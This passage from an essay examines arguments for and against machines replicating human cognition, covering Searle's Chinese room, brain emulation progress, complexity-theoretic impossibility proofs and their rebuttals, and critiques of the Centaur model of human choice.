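The evidence for the first premise is strong but indirect. A stroke can take away a person's speech, and an anaesthetic can stop thought, so cognition depends on the brain. It could still involve something more, as Feser believes, and anyone who agrees with him can reject the premise. But many critics of AI accept it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the philosopher John Searle, "no friend of AI", as saying that our bodies and brains are machines.

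The second premise comes from computer science. The Church–Turing thesis is that a simple kind of computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936, can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much broader version, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now often called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because he thought the principle failed in classical physics, where quantities vary continuously and a system can have infinitely many states.

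The principle is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and physicists don't yet know all of them. The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate. Few neuroscientists agree with him, but nobody can rule out such a process by logic alone.

The principle also sets no limit on how long a simulation takes. To describe 300 particles that can each be in two states, an ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brains are probably easier to simulate. Neurons are warm and noisy, and most neuroscientists think that their signals don't depend on delicate quantum states, so an approximate simulation on an ordinary computer might be enough. The principle doesn't establish this, so the claim needs evidence from neuroscience.

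### Simulating and duplicating

Searle rejected the third premise. He argued that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and that there is no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes out good answers by matching the shapes of the symbols to the rules. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He argued that this holds even for a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, because the man could carry it out by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes and still not understand Chinese.

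A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still understand nothing.

A simulated pocket calculator gives real answers to sums, unlike a simulated storm, which moves no water. A calculator works by turning some symbols into others, which any suitable machine can do. Rapaport argues that an emulation can be the real thing when it copies information processing, and he includes cognition in this class.

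Searle's objection doesn't matter if we only want to replicate results, because he granted that the room's answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's. It also does little to weaken the claim that a machine follows the same steps as a person. The objection concerns understanding and conscious experience. The dispute is over whether simulating these would produce them, as simulating arithmetic produces real arithmetic, or would not, as simulating rain makes nothing wet. Nobody has proposed an experiment that both sides would accept as settling it.

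### How far has brain emulation got?

A brain emulation is a simulation detailed enough to behave like the brain it copies. To build one, researchers need at least a map of the connections between neurons and a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs. The mapping has advanced quickly:

| Brain or part of a brain | Size | Connections (synapses) | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons | About 7,000 | 1986 |
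| Fruit fly | About 139,000 neurons | About 50 million | 2024 |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 200,000 cells | About 520 million | 2025 |
| Whole human brain | About 86 billion neurons | Roughly 100 trillion | None |

In 2026 a complete map of a human brain is still a distant prospect. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. When researchers imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, they produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of data. A whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it in the same detail would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes.

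A wiring map is also not enough to reproduce a brain. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, how it changes with experience, or how chemicals in the surrounding fluid affect it. We can still sometimes learn a lot from the wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fruit fly's brain with very simple model neurons. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The simulation reproduces this reflex well, but a real fly also learns, gets tired and looks for a mate.

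Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if we include related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. They track progress towards copying the brain's activity but leave out whether an emulation would be conscious, so they take no side on Searle's objection.

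### Are brains too complex to model?

Slow progress doesn't show that a goal is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith tried to show just that in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport sets out their argument, which comes down to this:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
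3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough to predict them.
4. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, a system whose many parts interact so that its behaviour depends on its whole history and never settles into a stable average. Turbulent water is one of their simplest examples. They argue that even an approximate model will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. For instance, if a model's error starts at one part in a billion and doubles every hundredth of a second, the model will be useless after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds.

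Rapaport's main reply is that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model a complex system or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second, but their evidence supports only the first. They compare a thinking machine to a perpetual motion machine, which would break a known law of physics, and to a solution to the halting problem (identifying every program that runs forever), which Turing proved impossible, but they have no comparable proof. They review existing kinds of mathematics, find them all inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no suitable new kind will appear. Rapaport suggests that people could have said the same about the motion of the planets before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

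Rapaport also denies that the model has to be so accurate. A balloonist doesn't need to track the atoms in the balloon, and people get by with very incomplete knowledge of the world. They have to, because anyone who tried to take in every detail would be unable to act.

The growth of errors is less of a problem than it sounds for the same reason. Weather is a complex system too, and forecasters can't say whether it will rain in a given town three months from now, yet their simulations produce storms that look and behave like real ones. A simulated brain would likewise soon have different thoughts from the brain it was copied from. But sleeping ten minutes longer would also have changed the original brain's later thoughts, without making its owner any less intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith have a good case that we can't predict what one particular person will say next year, but replicating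 human cognition doesn't require such predictions.

Their first premise is weaker still, because it rules out every way of reaching human results except copying the brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." One of the book's more specific claims is that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Engineers have since trained neural networks to converse using text from the internet, and in the Turing test that Chen and colleagues cite, judges usually mistook one of these networks for a person.

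### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

Language models learn from examples of what people have written, without any map of a brain. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that this approach can't produce human-like cognition in practice. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they offer a theorem. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that cognition is a form of computation, so a program for it exists, but they claim that nobody can find that program in a reasonable time.

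They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves like a person in new situations. Van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier than a real engineer's in several ways:

- Her examples contain no errors, and nothing biases the selection.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
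- A program that meets the requirement is certain to exist.
- She only has to succeed with a small probability, and her program only has to do slightly better than chance.

The last condition sets a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and in each situation 10 of them are things a person might do. A program that picks at random will look human 1 per cent of the time. The required margin above chance can shrink as situations take more bits to describe, as long as it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the number of bits. If a situation takes 100 bits to describe, the margin might be 1/100², and a success rate of 1.01 per cent would be enough.

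The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. In the puzzle, we see strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. We know that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, which means that no method can solve every such puzzle in a reasonable time if, as most computer scientists believe, a large family of famously hard problems has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

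1. Suppose that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run the method on these examples several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If one of them beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no such program.
5. We have now solved the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So no fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.

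Calling the task "intractable" means that the work becomes unmanageable as the situations get more complicated, though some cases may still be easy. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for situations of n bits, 20 bits take about a million steps, which a computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish in a thousandth of a second. With 100 bits, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but behaves differently from people in exponentially many situations.

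### Whose behaviour does the theorem cover?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the second step. The strings and labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle needn't have anything to do with people, so a method could be very good at learning human behaviour and very bad at these puzzles. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn every pattern that a fast program could generate, which is much harder than learning the patterns in what people do.

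Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if sound, would also rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so we could replace "what people do" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet". It would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The same reasoning would show that a program can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

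Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English seldom put words in a random order. A learning method can use this structure if its design suits the data, as the design of the first networks to do well on ImageNet suited natural images. Children also learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, starting with a brain suited to the task.

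Guerzhoy isn't convinced by one possible defence of the theorem, that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the puzzles because people can carry out almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including encrypting a message. Examples that include the person's working may be much easier to learn from. If the examples leave out the secret key, nobody could predict the encrypted message, however intelligent they were, so it doesn't matter if a machine can't either.

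I think Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved human-like AI infeasible. But he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and human behaviour might still be too hard to learn. Even if someone repaired the theorem, it would cover only engineers who work from examples of behaviour, and not those who also get information by scanning a brain.

### Centaur and ten million human choices

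A model called Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), comes closest to Dr. Ingenia's project. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote them out as text. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, extra training on data from 90 per cent of the participants. The training kept the model's original parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. It took about five days on a single processor.

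Centaur predicts the next choice a person will make. Its score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. Assigning equal probability to two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
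| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the person's choice, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models, because psychologists usually fit them to each individual, and here each model had to use one set of values for everybody.

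The new tasks differed in how closely they resembled the training data. The data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The logical reasoning task was further from anything in the data, and Centaur assigned people's answers a probability of only about 19 per cent. Its questions came from a law school admission test. If they kept that test's usual five options, assigning each option a probability of 20 per cent would have scored slightly better.

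Even so, Centaur predicts human choices far better than chance in a wide range of experiments, which is more than Dr. Ingenia had to achieve. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that choosing between a few options is a very simple situation, and that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complicated.

### Predicting a person and behaving like one

A rule can predict most of a person's choices without behaving like that person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap. Suppose a player chooses the first machine until round 55, notices the change, and chooses the second until round 100. A rule that says "the player will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the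 99 choices after the first. But a program that played the game by repeating its own last choice would never switch machines.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama, which was worse at prediction, behaved more like the standard model of human learning they used for comparison. Centaur also did badly at a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The player has to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

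The two teams disagree about another gambling task. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing by itself, scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar extent. The task was designed to reveal people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't do this. Comparing total scores can miss this kind of difference.

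Centaur can also differ from people by outperforming them. According to the abstract of a news article in Science (2025), critics said that it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. Recalling more digits would raise its score on a memory test, but it is an error in a model of human memory, which should reproduce the human limit of about seven.

### Does Centaur use the information that people use?

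*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur follows an experiment's instructions. On four tasks, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. When they removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still did better than those models on two of the four tasks. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

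The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur predicts what a person did, and the record it was given showed a person who plainly wasn't pressing J every time. A human psychologist making the same prediction would have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found stronger evidence that such models use more than past choices. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with generic text. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance.

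But Oh and Gobet also found that the models' abilities depended heavily on the experiments being familiar. In familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new people's behavior as well as their version of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen models did better than the best model that had received no extra training. Similarly, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that Centaur's simulations helped make discoveries about a task close to its training data, and recommends using human participants for tasks further away.

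None of this makes Centaur a theory of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism and could fit almost any data with regular patterns. A news page from Radboud University compares AI models of this kind to tide tables, which predicted high water long before anyone understood what caused the tides. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. They also found that Centaur's internal states predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although the improvement was tiny for people reading sentences. This is weak evidence that Centaur and people share a method, because two systems can have related internal states when they handle the same information, even if they process it differently.

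A good predictor can still help researchers find a method. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. An AI model generated a possible rule, in which people count the good ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. In every case where the rule failed and Centaur succeeded, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. They therefore changed the rule to one in which people always weigh both considerations, and it then predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. Unlike Centaur, the new rule describes how people might decide, and psychologists can test it.

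### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block explained in 1981 why behaviour alone can't reveal the method. Maudlin's look-up table is a version of the machine he described. Block limited the conversation to a fixed length, such as an hour, so that the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers write down every sensible one in advance. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and types the next line. Block thought that all the intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers, and that the machine itself had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

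Nobody could build a table for an hour of conversation, but we could build one for a short psychology experiment. Suppose people choose between two slot machines ten times, and each choice wins or loses. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories before the tenth choice. With enough participants, we could record how often people chose the first machine after each history. No model given only the history could predict the tenth choice better than this table. Yet the table doesn't learn from a win, feel tempted by a long shot or forget the first round.

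Centaur makes reasonable predictions about people and stories it wasn't trained on, so it isn't a table like this. But the table shows that even perfect prediction within a fixed experiment doesn't reveal the method behind it. To learn more, we have to change the experiment. If we add an eleventh round or a third slot machine, a person can keep playing, but the table has no entry for the new situation. Centaur did much worse than people at card sorting, which was a change of this kind.

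### What the missing definition leaves open

If a company announces that its system has replicated human cognition, it may mean that the system matches people's results in 160 psychology experiments, which we can check. It may instead mean that the system thinks as people do. To check that, we need tests like those of Namazova and colleagues, and an agreement about how close is close enough. Without a definition, the company can correctly claim success by the easiest standard while its critics correctly deny it by the hardest.

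The same gap affects proofs of impossibility. Guerzhoy lists a precise definition of "human-like" among the things any repaired version of the theorem would need, because nobody can prove a task intractable without specifying it exactly. A proof that replication is possible would need one too. The missing definition therefore supports neither side, and it doesn't limit what engineers can build.
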